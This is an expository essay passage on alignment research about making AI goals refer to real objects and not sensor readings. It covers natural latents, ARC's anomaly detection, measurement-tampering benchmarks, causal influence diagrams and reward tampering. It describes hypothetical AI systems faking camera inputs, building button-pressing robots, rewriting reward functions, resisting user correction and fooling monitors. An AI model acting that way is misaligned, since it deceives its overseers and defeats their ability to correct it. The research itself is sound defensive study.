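The farm that grew the strawberry also makes a difference to every sensor, since without its delivery there would be nothing to photograph, weigh or smell. Whether screening off excludes the farm depends on what happens between the farm and the sensors.

Suppose User1 eats one in ten delivered strawberries on the way to the pedestal. On days with a delivery, the camera and the scale still agree more often than they would by chance, because both respond to whether the strawberry reached the pedestal. The gap is about 5 percentage points (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.85 × 0.70). So the delivery fails the test and the strawberry on the pedestal passes.

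If User1 never eats a strawberry and no strawberries come from anywhere else, the delivery and the strawberry always occur together, so both pass the test. The designer then needs to prefer the *latest* common cause. In a single chain, preferring the latest cause selected User2's judgement. With separate sensors, it selects the strawberry, because anything later affects only some of the readings.

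### A person who reads every sensor

That works only if the routes from the strawberry stay separate, and with human feedback they usually converge in one person's judgment. Suppose User2 looks at all three readings, judges whether there is a strawberry, and then fills in a form with boxes for "looks right", "weighs right" and "smells right". The AI learns from the form.

Say her opinion is positive on 95% of trials with a strawberry and 5% of trials without one. She ticks each box with probability 0.99 if her opinion is positive and 0.01 if it isn't. When there is a strawberry, she ticks any given box 94.1% of the time. If the boxes were independent on those trials, she would tick both boxes in any given pair 88.5% of the time, but she ticks both 93.1% of the time. So her opinion, unlike the strawberry, screens the boxes off from one another. The rule therefore selects her opinion, and using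 three boxes instead of one button hasn't helped.

The designer could train the AI directly on the sensor readings, or put three people in separate rooms, each with one sensor and one button. Even then, their mistakes may have a common source. For example, if all three people hear User1 call out "strawberry!", the announcement may affect all three button presses.

A shared computer that passes the sensor data to the AI is less of a problem. If it never malfunctions in training, it explains none of the agreement there, so on the fixed reading the AI gains nothing by hacking it later. A shared power supply that sometimes fails does explain some of the agreement, because the sensors all fail at once. The designer could leave out trials with a power cut, but it would be a mistake to leave out every trial on which the sensors disagree. Even sensors with random outputs would agree perfectly on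 the remaining trials, without a common cause.

### Natural latents

Screening off also lets in causes with irrelevant detail. A variable that records both whether there is a strawberry and what day of the week it is will screen off the sensors as well as the strawberry does. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use a second condition that excludes the day of the week. A *latent* is a variable in a model that nobody observes directly. It is a *natural latent* over some observations if it meets two conditions:

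- **Mediation.** The observations are independent of one another, given the latent.
- **Redundancy.** Each observation by itself is enough to determine the latent.

Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives us no information about the detailed state of a distant one, so the temperature mediates between them.

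The central theorem concerns two latents, Λ and Λ′, over the same observations. If Λ mediates between the observations and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. The intuition is that anything we can work out from either of two observations alone is information they share, and all the information they share has to pass through the mediator. Two natural latents over the same observations therefore contain the same information.

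Wentworth and Lorell use this to ask when two agents' concepts must match. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between them. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part is the central theorem. The "only if" part follows because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. Once we fix X₁, it has no variation left to correlate with X₂, so it mediates between the two. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, and it therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

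If Alice is User1 and Bob is the AI, the theorem gives conditions under which the AI's model must contain the information in User1's concept of a strawberry, even if the model represents it very differently. This partly answers the pointers problem, since it guarantees that something in the AI's model matches User1's word.

Mediation and redundancy also help determine how broad the referent should be. "Red thing" is too broad, because tomatoes and strawberries differ in both weight and smell, so those two readings are still correlated when we know only that the object is red. "Strawberry from User1's usual supermarket" is too narrow, because we can't tell from the scale which supermarket a strawberry came from. The two conditions correspond roughly to "enough" and "required" in Yablo's account of proportionality, but they apply to several effects at once.

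Real sensors meet the conditions only approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell prove that small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in the conclusion. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, so the theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

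The strawberry sensors are much worse. Whether there is a strawberry is one bit of information. The camera and the smell detector each leave 0.38 bits of uncertainty about it, and the scale leaves 0.60. For the camera and the smell detector, the same bound is 0.76 bits out of one, which is almost no guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell recommend pooling many observations into a few large groups, so we could take hundreds of photographs and hundreds of smell readings. That would average out random errors, but not errors that recur in every photograph, such as a plastic strawberry that looks real.

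A more basic limitation is that the theorems are about one fixed probability distribution. If the sensors never make mistakes in training, the strawberry, the camera's reading and the scale's reading always have the same value. All three are then natural latents over the readings, so they are equivalent under the theorem. Their values stop matching when the AI holds a picture in front of the camera, which changes the distribution. Wentworth and Lorell set out to explain when concepts are translatable, and tampering is a different problem. Solving it requires a way to tell, in a new situation, whether the readings agree for the same reason as before.

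### Gliders in the Game of Life

In the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), Paul Christiano describes the center's proposal to identify something hidden in a model by finding the reason for a correlation in the model's output. The center, usually known as ARC, is a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment.

The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step under simple rules. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further down and to the right. In Christiano's example, scientists who know none of this have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor shows whether its own cell is alive.

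Sensors A and B each fire on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a "glider" without knowing what it is made of.

They then train a model to predict the readings. Suppose it learns to fill a large grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, run the rules for 1,000 steps, and read off the two cells. Gliders now appear inside the model, though nothing labels them. The search for the reason behind the correlation goes like this:

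1. Treat every cell as independent. The share of live cells then falls from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two. This estimate contains no connection between A and B, so it predicts only coincidences.
2. Add a specific series of events. The five cells of a glider happen to appear at the start, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell. Nothing gets in the glider's way, and the rules carry it through A and then, 100 steps later, through B.
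3. Recalculate. The predicted rate is now about 0.004% per step, which is 40 times the rate of coincidences and within a factor of three of the observed rate.

Christiano calls this kind of reasoning a *heuristic argument*. It is weaker than a proof because it assumes that things are independent until someone finds a reason they aren't. Here the reason is that a glider appears and its path is clear. When A and B fire in a new case, a computer can check whether both of these things actually happened. If one glider sets off A and a different one sets off B, A and B still fire, but not for the usual reason.

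The scientists don't have to understand the argument for this to work. In a reply to a reader, Christiano said that they could follow the argument through the model's internals if they wanted to. It is enough for the method to examine those internals, even if the scientists never do, which would be a great advantage for an AI with trillions of parameters.

### Glider guns and the latest common cause

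The farm problem reappears in this example. Some patterns, called glider guns, produce a steady stream of gliders. A glider from a gun is still a glider, but the method would flag it as abnormal because the explanation the scientists found includes gliders appearing by chance at the start. Similarly, an AI that had only ever seen people deliver strawberries might reject one that a drone delivered.

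Christiano's suggested remedy is to pick out the latest common cause. We search for explanations that cover

- the correlation between A and B in training,
- A firing in the new case, and
- B firing in the new case.

If any such explanation fails to account for the two firing together in the new case, we flag the case. With a glider gun, an explanation of why B fired has to mention the glider that passed through A on a clear path. Combined with the explanation from training, that accounts for both firings. If A and B fired for unrelated reasons, we could explain each without connecting them. Christiano notes that it isn't clear what a correlation on a single occasion means, and he wasn't sure the idea would work.

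### A lookalike that fools every sensor

Christiano imagines that in rare cases an acorn, a small pattern like the glider, grows between the two sensors and sets off both at the right times. "Glider or acorn" would then explain slightly more of the correlation than "glider" does.

Proportionality favored "strawberry or convincing lookalike" over "strawberry", however rare the lookalikes were. ARC's approach reverses this. The scientists set a threshold, such as 99.9% of the correlation in training, and look for any explanation that reaches it without covering the new case. If an explanation that leaves out acorns still accounts for 99.99% of the correlation, they flag every acorn.

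Suppose all three strawberry sensors are positive on 500 training trials, but on three of those trials the object is a fake with the right look, weight and smell. Real strawberries alone explain 497 of the 500 trials, or 99.4%. The method flags the next fake if the threshold is 99%, but at 99.9% it doesn't, and the fakes become part of what the goal is about.

A low threshold can also make the method flag too many cases. Suppose four of the real strawberries came from a greenhouse. An explanation that leaves them out still covers 99.2% of the trials, so at a threshold of 99% the method flags the next greenhouse strawberry along with the next fake. Every new case has some feature that was rare in training, so this version of the method could flag everything.

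Christiano hopes to solve this by looking at which facts the explanation uses. The usual explanation of why a strawberry sets off the sensors never uses the fact that it grew outdoors, so it should still apply to one that didn't. A plastic fake needs a different explanation, involving a factory that copies the look of strawberries. This seems the most promising answer so far to the disjunction problem, because it can treat two equally rare objects differently. But nobody has the exact account it requires of when an explanation uses a fact.

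Christiano applies the approach to Yudkowsky's strawberry problem directly, using the shape, color, seeds and flavor as the observations and a threshold of 99.9999%. The goal refers to whatever normally makes these properties occur together:

| Object on the plate | Counts as a strawberry? | Why its properties go together |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with the right look and flavor | No | Someone designed it to match |
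| Atom-for-atom copy | No | A machine copied them all |
| Berry from a plant with a synthesized copy of a strawberry's genome | No | A laboratory put the genes together |
| Strawberry that a robot picked in a field | Yes | The usual reason |
| Smashed strawberry, rebuilt to look as good as new | No | Someone reassembled it |

The robot-picked strawberry passes only if the latest common cause idea works. Christiano would let the rebuilt strawberry pass if the smashed one also counts as a strawberry.

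Christiano first thought that rejecting the perfect copy was a mistake, but later decided it was exactly right. If you ask an AI to move you across town, you don't want it to kill you and build a replica at the destination. This argument is convincing for people but less so for fruit, since someone who wants to eat a strawberry has no reason to reject an atomic copy. The correlation among an object's properties doesn't determine how much its history matters, which depends on what the teachers want the object for.

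### Detecting abnormal explanations

A glider detector built this way can also work as a general alarm. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, cameras, and a model that very accurately predicts what the cameras will show. We want to know whether the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault or only that someone will make it look that way. Mechanistic anomaly detection would find the reason the cameras showed a diamond in training, and raise an alarm when they show one for a different reason.

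The problem becomes urgent when an AI uses such a model to plan. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that people might choose actions because the predicted outcomes look good, without being able to tell which of those outcomes are actually good.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved most of its effort to an earlier step. In November 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* reported a shift to the more concrete goal of predicting a neural network's outputs better than we could by running it on random inputs. The reasoning is supposed to be *mechanistic*, meaning that it works from the network's internals and never assumes that unseen behavior will resemble observed behavior. A designer who trusts the sensors after training because they were right during training is making that assumption.

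*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) makes some progress on this goal. It presents a method for estimating the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights. The method tracks the statistics of the signals from layer to layer without running the network, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the next step, handling trained networks, to be much harder.

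Anomaly detection has made little progress. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Mike Winer, writing in a personal capacity, describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has stated the hope that it will work as a well-defined mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for it, and Winer can't say how it would work, though some colleagues remain optimistic. Winer thinks that if it did work, it could distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because somebody hacked the cameras.

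Winer also describes an obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a finished AI's workings were scrambled like this, a search for reasons inside it would fail. ARC therefore hopes to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

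Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. In a footnote, he says he still believes explanations of observed regularities will help define what an AI should aim for "in terms of the causes of those regularities". This idea is very close to the difference-making rule. ARC hasn't worked on the idea much recently, because Christiano thinks finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck.

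### Experiments with tampered measurements

Other researchers have tested simpler detectors that don't need a theory of explanation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four sets of text examples. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements of whether something happened. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a *real positive* if it did happen and a *fake positive* if it didn't.

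In one set, short Python programs simulate the diamond story. A "protector" takes one to four actions and a "robber" takes three to five. Three measurements then check the vault for something with a diamond's shine, hardness and printed name. In a fake positive, the robber might take the diamond while a rock of equal hardness remains in the vault and altered functions return the expected shine and name.

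A detector learns from two groups of examples. In the *trusted* group, the measurements always match the truth. In the *untrusted* group, they sometimes don't, and the detector isn't told when. This is a reasonable model of strawberry training, where User1 and User2 can vouch for the early trials but not for what the AI does later.

| Task | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
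| Is the diamond still in the vault? | Shine, hardness, printed name | 25,000 | 8% |
| Will the AI in a story really meet its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor | 3,825 | 13% |
| Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three properties of a rewritten version | 5,313 | 2% |
| Is a computer program correct? | Five to ten test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% |

Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing gives 50%. They also trained a detector on the true answers to estimate the highest achievable score.

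On the diamond task, four methods beat the simple baselines, although the paper's text and its summary table disagree about how close they came to the ceiling. On the stories, the best method was well above the baselines but far from the ceiling, and some of the others tended to rate the fakes *higher*. On the text task, the best method beat the baselines but was also far from the ceiling. On the programming task, the simple baselines did better than the more elaborate methods. The underlying language model was poor at predicting even the test results, which were the measurements for that task, so a detector couldn't get much out of it.

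The method that did best on the stories and the texts relies on several measurements. When they disagree, something like tampering has probably happened but only partly worked. The detector learns what these cases have in common and looks for it in cases where every measurement is positive.

The strawberry example shows why this might work. If an honest AI drops the strawberry on the way, all three sensors are negative. If a dishonest AI fakes the picture and the smell but forgets the weight, the sensors disagree. So failed tampering leaves evidence that honest failure doesn't. But a single fake object with the right look, weight and smell will fool all the sensors or be missing from all of them, so there may be no half-successful attempts to learn from. The same may be true if the AI hires one competent person to do all the faking.

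The diamond data also contain a version of the backup problem. In half of the generated examples, the diamond is in the vault and every measurement is positive, but at least one measurement would have been positive without the diamond. A diamond detector should accept these examples, while a tampering detector should reject them. Roger and colleagues left them out of the test set because either kind of detector could remove an AI's incentive to tamper. The choice between detectors still matters for deciding what a goal refers to, because an AI that wants the diamond to be safe has achieved its goal in all of these examples.

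Later work has tried to detect abnormal causes from a model's internal activity. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag when models with deliberately built-in quirks faced cases that differed substantially from the training environment. They tried many internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from abnormal cases very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

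These detectors measure how unusual a case is, not whether the usual cause is present. They may flag a real strawberry because it is the first to arrive by drone, and they may miss a plastic one on the usual pedestal, in the usual light, if the model has never learned to tell it from fruit.

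## Specifying reward with an explicit causal model

A designer could draw the causal graph first and mark the variable that the goal is about, instead of asking which cause of the button presses the goal refers to. In the strawberry case, the designer would mark S, the real strawberry on the pedestal. Someone would still have to make the AI pursue the marked variable and check that this variable matches what the teachers had in mind. But a marked graph makes it much easier to see which tricks would be rewarded.

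### Drawing the strawberry case

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse AI systems with *causal influence diagrams*. These are causal graphs with three kinds of node:

- *decision nodes*, drawn as squares, whose values the agent chooses,
- *utility nodes*, drawn as diamonds, whose total the agent tries to make as large as possible, and
- *chance nodes*, drawn as circles, for everything else.

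An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for causal influence. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Here is the strawberry case after training, when the AI can act and its reward is a button press:

| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| A, what the AI does | Decision | Whatever the AI has observed |
| S, real strawberry on the pedestal | Chance | A |
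| L, lookalike on the pedestal | Chance | A |
| I, strawberry-like image | Chance | S, L, A |
| J, User2's judgement | Chance | I, A |
| B, button press | Chance | J, A |
| R, reward | Utility | B |

The model has an arrow from A to I because the AI can hold up a picture, and an arrow from A to B because it can build a robot. Arbital also notes that the AI could change how the button affects its reward signal or take over the signal itself. Either would add an arrow from A to R.

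Everitt and colleagues define precisely when an AI has a reason to control a particular variable X. Suppose the AI makes its best decision, but X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. If this changes the expected utility, the AI was using X as a tool. If X is used this way under every optimal policy, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on X.

Suppose fetching a strawberry leads to a press nine times out of ten, and building the robot always leads to one. The AI's best decision is then to build the robot. If S were set to the value it would have had if the AI had decided to fetch a strawberry, the robot would still press, so there is no incentive on S. If B were instead set to the value it would have had under that decision, the expected reward would fall from 1 to 0.9, so there is an incentive on B.

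We can often rule out an incentive without doing the arithmetic. Everitt and colleagues prove that an incentive on X is possible only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. They also prove that for every diagram with such a path, some set of numbers produces the incentive. But the path alone doesn't establish that the incentive exists. In the example, S lies on a path to the reward even though the AI has no use for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that intention, on its formal definition, shares these graphical criteria.

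Moving the arrow into R changes which nodes pass the test:

| Reward depends on | Other nodes the AI might have a reason to control |
|---|---|
| Button press | S, L, I, J, B |
| User2's judgement | S, L, I, J |
| Strawberry-like image | S, L, I |
| Real strawberry | S |

The last row is what the teachers want. If the AI can act again after seeing the image, it also has a reason to make the image more informative, for example by cleaning the lens.

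A designer can't make R depend directly on S, because something has to detect the strawberry, and the reward then depends on the detector. Everitt and colleagues suggest a partial solution for a system that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for each click. Such a system can get more clicks by making the user's opinions more extreme. If the reward is instead the number of clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user, changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward. Similarly, a designer could reward the presses predicted by a model of User2 as she was during training. The system would then have no reason to rewire her, but it would still have a reason to fool her.

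The method also requires the designer to already know the causal relationships. Everitt and colleagues think this is less of a problem than it sounds, because many of the relationships follow from how people build the system. The wire from the button to the AI is one example, but the designer can't learn much about what happens inside User2's head from how the system is built.

### Tampering with the reward function

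In practice, a program usually computes the reward, and designers often train that program on human feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes tampering with the *reward function*, by changing the program or the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the *inputs* to the program. The button robot tampers with the reward function if button presses train the program, while an AI that puts a picture in front of the camera tampers with the inputs.

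The paper works through the first kind in a small grid world where an AI can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want to give +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the AI visits the user's square, the user corrects the program. The AI can also flip either setting itself by standing on a particular square. What the best plan looks like depends on how the AI judges plans:

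| The AI judges a plan by… | What it does |
|---|---|
| the reward it will actually receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| its current reward function, allowing for later changes to its goal | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| its current reward function, ignoring later changes to its goal | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and gathers diamonds |
| the function the user intends, with the user's input as evidence | Visits the user at once, then gathers diamonds |
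| the function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Gathers diamonds |

The second and third rows use a remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2007. When the AI considers flipping a setting, it scores the result with its current function, which gives no points for flipped settings. But the function may change later, and the AI's future actions will then serve a different goal. An AI that takes this into account has a reason to protect its current function, even from the user, while one that plans as if its present goal will govern all its later actions has no reason to protect the function or to change it.

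This conclusion rests on two assumptions. The reward function must be *private*, which means it affects the world only through what the AI does. This assumption would fail if, for example, the AI could win other people's cooperation by visibly changing its goals. The function must also be *state-based*, which means it scores the state of the world and not the reward function itself. For the AI in the second row, the conclusion also requires that the reward function carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the AI might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

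Judging plans by the current function is a compromise between the fixed and shifting readings of the difference-making rule. The referent can change between steps, but the AI judges each plan by the referent it has before it acts. On the shifting reading, building a button robot achieved the goal because the robot changed what the goal was about. An AI that judged the plan by its current referent would gain nothing by building the robot, unless its goal was already about the button.

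The AI in the fourth row treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact about the world. To learn from User2, it needs the probability that she presses if the goal is real strawberries, and the probability that she presses if the goal is strawberry-like images. It can't learn these probabilities from experience because it never observes the intended function, so the designer has to specify them. A common choice is to assume that users pursue the intended goal roughly rationally, but this doesn't describe feedback that the AI has corrupted.

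The fifth row avoids that problem if the AI can learn how people's feedback shapes the reward function. It is close to the fixed reading, since it depends on what the causes would have produced if the AI hadn't interfered. It also has a similar weakness, because the AI may ignore a correction that User1 wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

### Tampering with the inputs

Tampering with inputs is harder to define. An AI that turns its camera changes the input, which is usually fine. If it holds a picture in front of the camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so in one sense the relationship between the world and the input hasn't changed. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* therefore defines tampering relative to the features of the world that matter for the task. The AI tampers if it pushes the relationship between those features and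 the input outside its intended range. In a footnote, the paper loosely defines this relationship by the effect that intervening on a feature would have on the input.

This difference-making test works well in the strawberry example. When the view is clear, adding or removing the real strawberry changes the image. It doesn't change the image if a picture blocks the view or a convincing plastic strawberry is already on the pedestal. If a robot is holding the button down, the strawberry doesn't affect whether the button is pressed. The test can detect all three tricks because each breaks a dependence that existed in training.

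But the test works only if someone has specified that real strawberries are what matters. If the designer specifies the strawberry-like image instead, a picture held up by the AI passes the test, because the image still makes a difference to the press.

The paper considers two remedies. The first is a reward function that depends on everything the AI has done and observed. If some fixed plan reliably does the task, this function can reward the AI only for following that plan. In the grid world, it would reward the AI for going one step up, going right and then stopping. This shows that a suitable reward function exists, but a designer who knows the right plan could program the plan in directly.

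The second remedy, from Bill Hibbard (2012), bases the reward on the AI's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An AI that holds a picture in front of its own camera knows that it is doing so. If the reward depends on whether the AI believes there is a strawberry on the pedestal, the AI gets no reward for holding up the picture.

This works only if the reward function decodes the AI's beliefs correctly. Suppose the AI stores "90% strawberry, 10% no strawberry" as the pair (0.9, 0.1). If it later reverses the order, a reward function written for the old order will reward an empty pedestal. An AI that plans around such changes may try to keep its model as it is. An AI that ignores them when planning has no reason to interfere with its model, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the AI's actions.

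The AI must also represent the feature. In the grid world, the AI can tape up to four fake diamonds to its camera, but adding a fifth clears its view. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model predict what the AI will see. If nobody ever cuts, eats or stores the strawberries, distinguishing real strawberries from plastic ones helps a model of the pedestal much less.

The paper says openly that its remedies leave another problem unsolved, which is how to specify a good reward function to begin with.

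### The pointers problem

To reward beliefs about strawberries, a designer has to find the part of the AI's model that represents strawberries. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that this is difficult even if we model people as much simpler than they are. Suppose a person is an ideal reasoner who has a causal graph of the world and chooses actions to maximise expected utility. Most of the variables in that utility function are latent, and the AI has a different and better graph. It is then unclear which variables in the AI's graph, or in the world, correspond to the ones the person cares about.

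The person can't simply supply the answers. We care about the happiness of people we will never meet or think about, but an AI may learn nothing from our choices about how much we care, because we can't affect those people. An AI that asks for feedback can also learn the wrong lesson. In one example, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves but misses other massacres that never made the news, so the AI concludes that people want massacres to stay out of the news.

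The AI could ask people to rank its actions instead of their results. But people can't foresee everything an action will do, and some actions don't fit into their picture of the world. Someone who lived before modern biology, for example, would have had no way to think about genetic engineering.

Wentworth sees a dilemma here. If the AI plans with the person's model, its predictions may be badly wrong. If it plans with its own model, the things the person cares about may not be defined. Some concepts should survive the translation, though. Even an alien would notice that examining one tree tells it something about other trees, so it would probably have a concept much like ours. (The theorems about natural latents came later and make this hope more precise.)

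One reviewer of the post sketched a formal solution. The AI starts with the person's coarse model of the world, which leaves out many details. Each more detailed hypothesis the AI considers comes with a map from its states to states in the coarse model. A detailed state gets the same reward as the coarse state it maps to. For example, a hypothesis about cells and sugars would map some arrangements of them to "strawberry" and others to "no strawberry".

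The map also has to respect how things change in the coarse model. If User1's model implies that a strawberry left out for a month goes mouldy, no acceptable map can send a lump of plastic to "strawberry". This seems like an advantage over learning from presses, because the coarse model includes what User1 knows about strawberries and not just how they look. The reviewer leaves open what kind of learning we can expect when several hypotheses fit all the observations equally well.

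### Does language already solve it?

One reader of the post thought that an advanced AI would understand very well what people mean. If so, we could pick out the right variable by describing the concept in English.

Wentworth replied that understanding isn't enough. Suppose we train an AI to get a button pressed, and tell it that we will press the button if it designs a fusion power generator. It might understand the request perfectly and still deliver a design with side effects that we won't notice until after we press the button. A suitable variable may exist in the AI, but we need a way to refer to it when we construct the training signal. The first reader answered that this was a separate problem about motivation. An alien could come to share our concept of happiness after a long conversation and still not care whether we are happy.

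Other readers weren't sure that the AI would understand. One suggested that its concept of a fusion generator might leave out the safety features that people take for granted. Another pointed out that "understanding what I mean" could involve having concepts that pick out the same things in the world as ours do, or just being extremely good at predicting how people respond to words. This is the strawberry problem again, since an AI that could predict everything User2 says would know that she calls the plastic fruit a strawberry.

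A later commenter argued that language models had more or less settled the matter. When asked to pass the butter, a language model controlling a robot passes the butter you meant, although nobody has located its concept of butter. This is good evidence that an AI can learn concepts of roughly the right breadth from text. Text includes many accounts of fakes, mistakes and misleading appearances, while a record of button presses includes none. User2 may call the plastic fruit a strawberry, but an AI that has learned from text can predict that she would take this back after biting into it.

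However, we can't tell what the AI is aiming for from how it handles ordinary requests. The goals "pass the butter" and "pass something this person will accept as butter" lead to the same behaviour at almost every breakfast. They lead to different behaviour when a convincing substitute is easier to get, and the AI's skill with words doesn't determine which goal it will then pursue.

### Finding the content in a brain

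June Ku proposes to find what people's thoughts are about by examining their brains. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes that an AI has unlimited computing power and already knows how everything in the world works causally at a low level, including the brains of adult humans. Like PreDCA, the proposal takes the AI's goal from people themselves instead of their labels.

The AI first looks for the decision algorithm that each brain carries out. An algorithm qualifies if it mirrors the brain's causal processes. We can let the brain run and then translate its new state into the algorithm's terms, or translate first and then run the algorithm, and the result must be the same. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a later outline, says that the best algorithm should also

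- give a compact description of how the brain changes,
- have coherent probabilities,
- choose sensible means to its ends, and
- explain as much of the brain as possible.

The AI then works out what the algorithm's internal symbols mean. The simplest symbols refer only to the brain's own sensory states, and the others are logical and causal combinations of these. Ku says that a system must acquire the ability to refer to things outside itself, which it does by reasoning in a way that is better explained as thinking about the cause of certain sensory states than about the states alone.

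This differs from the causal theory of reference, on which User2's thought is about strawberries because strawberries cause it. For Ku, the thought contains a description and refers to whatever fits it. Suppose User2 judges that there is a strawberry and then notices a picture taped to the camera. She takes back her judgement and goes to look at the pedestal. This makes sense if she was thinking about what caused the image, but it would be strange if she was thinking about the image itself, which hasn't changed.

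One critic objected that a brain's inner workings may not be enough to determine its goals. For example, we can't tell whether a simple thermostat is trying to warm or cool a room until we know whether its switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that systems this simple refer only to their own sensory states. That seems a reasonable answer for thermostats, but User2, unlike a thermostat, reasons about causes.

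"The cause of this sensory state" is still too vague, because light and lenses are causes too. But User2's description can also specify, for example, that the cause is solid, grew on a plant and would taste sweet. This is the descriptive part that Devitt and Sterelny thought any causal theory of reference needs, and Ku gives an account of where an AI could find it.

The calculation would take an enormous amount of computation, because the AI has to consider how each brain would respond to every possible input. Ku says that one part is strictly uncomputable and would need an approximation, and jokes that the rest may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". The first version also takes as given which things exist in the world, so an AI would need to get its list of variables elsewhere.

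### What behaviour leaves open

If the AI can't scan User2's brain, it might try to work out her model of the world from what she does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on a closely related kind of inference, in which we watch an AI in one environment and try to predict what it will do in another. They assume the AI has some causal model of the world and always takes the action that is best according to that model. They also assume the AI is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where we watch it. The observer sees the AI's decisions, their results and how well they turned out.

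In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. We want to know which one it would choose for patients whose second drug holds their blood pressure at a particular value. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree exactly on everything in the original data but lead to opposite choices:

| Chance of success | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
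| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

We can't tell which model the AI has by watching it treat the original patients, no matter how long we watch. The data rule out any model in which treatment 0 is better by more than 40 percentage points, but they don't rule out either choice.

Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. Let z be the value that the new situation imposes. If the AI knows nothing else about the case when it decides, their condition for ruling out treatment d* in favour of treatment d simplifies to

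P(z and success, given d) + P(z and failure, given d*) > 1

Neither probability can be larger than the probability of z. So if the treatment doesn't affect how often z occurs, an observer can rule something out only if z occurred in more than half of the original cases. In the medical example, z occurred in 40%.

This makes it hard to predict what an AI will do when it can fool its camera. If pictures covered the lens in 1% of training trials, even the best possible data cannot rule out a gap between two actions as low as −98 percentage points, where the lowest possible value is −100.

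We can narrow the range of possibilities by watching the AI in several environments or by making assumptions about causal structure, for instance that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. An observer who knows that something about the situation has changed, but not how, can't rule anything out.

So far the observer has known what the AI is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a proxy, such as its own notion of health instead of the measurement its designers chose. If the proxy is positive at least 90% of the time when the measurement is positive, the guaranteed lower limits for the two preferences fall from −40 and −80 points to −64 and −82. If we know nothing about how the proxy relates to the measurement, both limits fall to −100, and we can infer nothing from behaviour in training about behaviour elsewhere. A goal about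 button presses is this kind of proxy for a goal about strawberries.

The proofs don't depend on what the agent is made of. If User2 chose her actions in the same way, an AI that only watched her at work would face the same limits when predicting her choices in a new situation. The examples in *The Pointers Problem* suggest that her values are even harder to infer, because some of them never affect her choices.

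### Comparing the approaches

In this table, the reward function in the second row scores camera images, and the difference-making rule has the fixed reading.

| Approach | What someone must supply | Who or what picks the node | Plastic strawberry | Held-up picture | Button robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence diagram with utility on S | A causal graph that includes real strawberries, and a way to reward S | The designer | Fails | Fails | Fails |
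| Current reward function | A reward function that is already right | Whoever wrote or trained the function | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails if presses only train the function |
| Rewards for beliefs | An AI that represents strawberries, and a way to read its beliefs | Whoever decides which beliefs to reward | Fails if the AI represents the difference | Fails | Fails |
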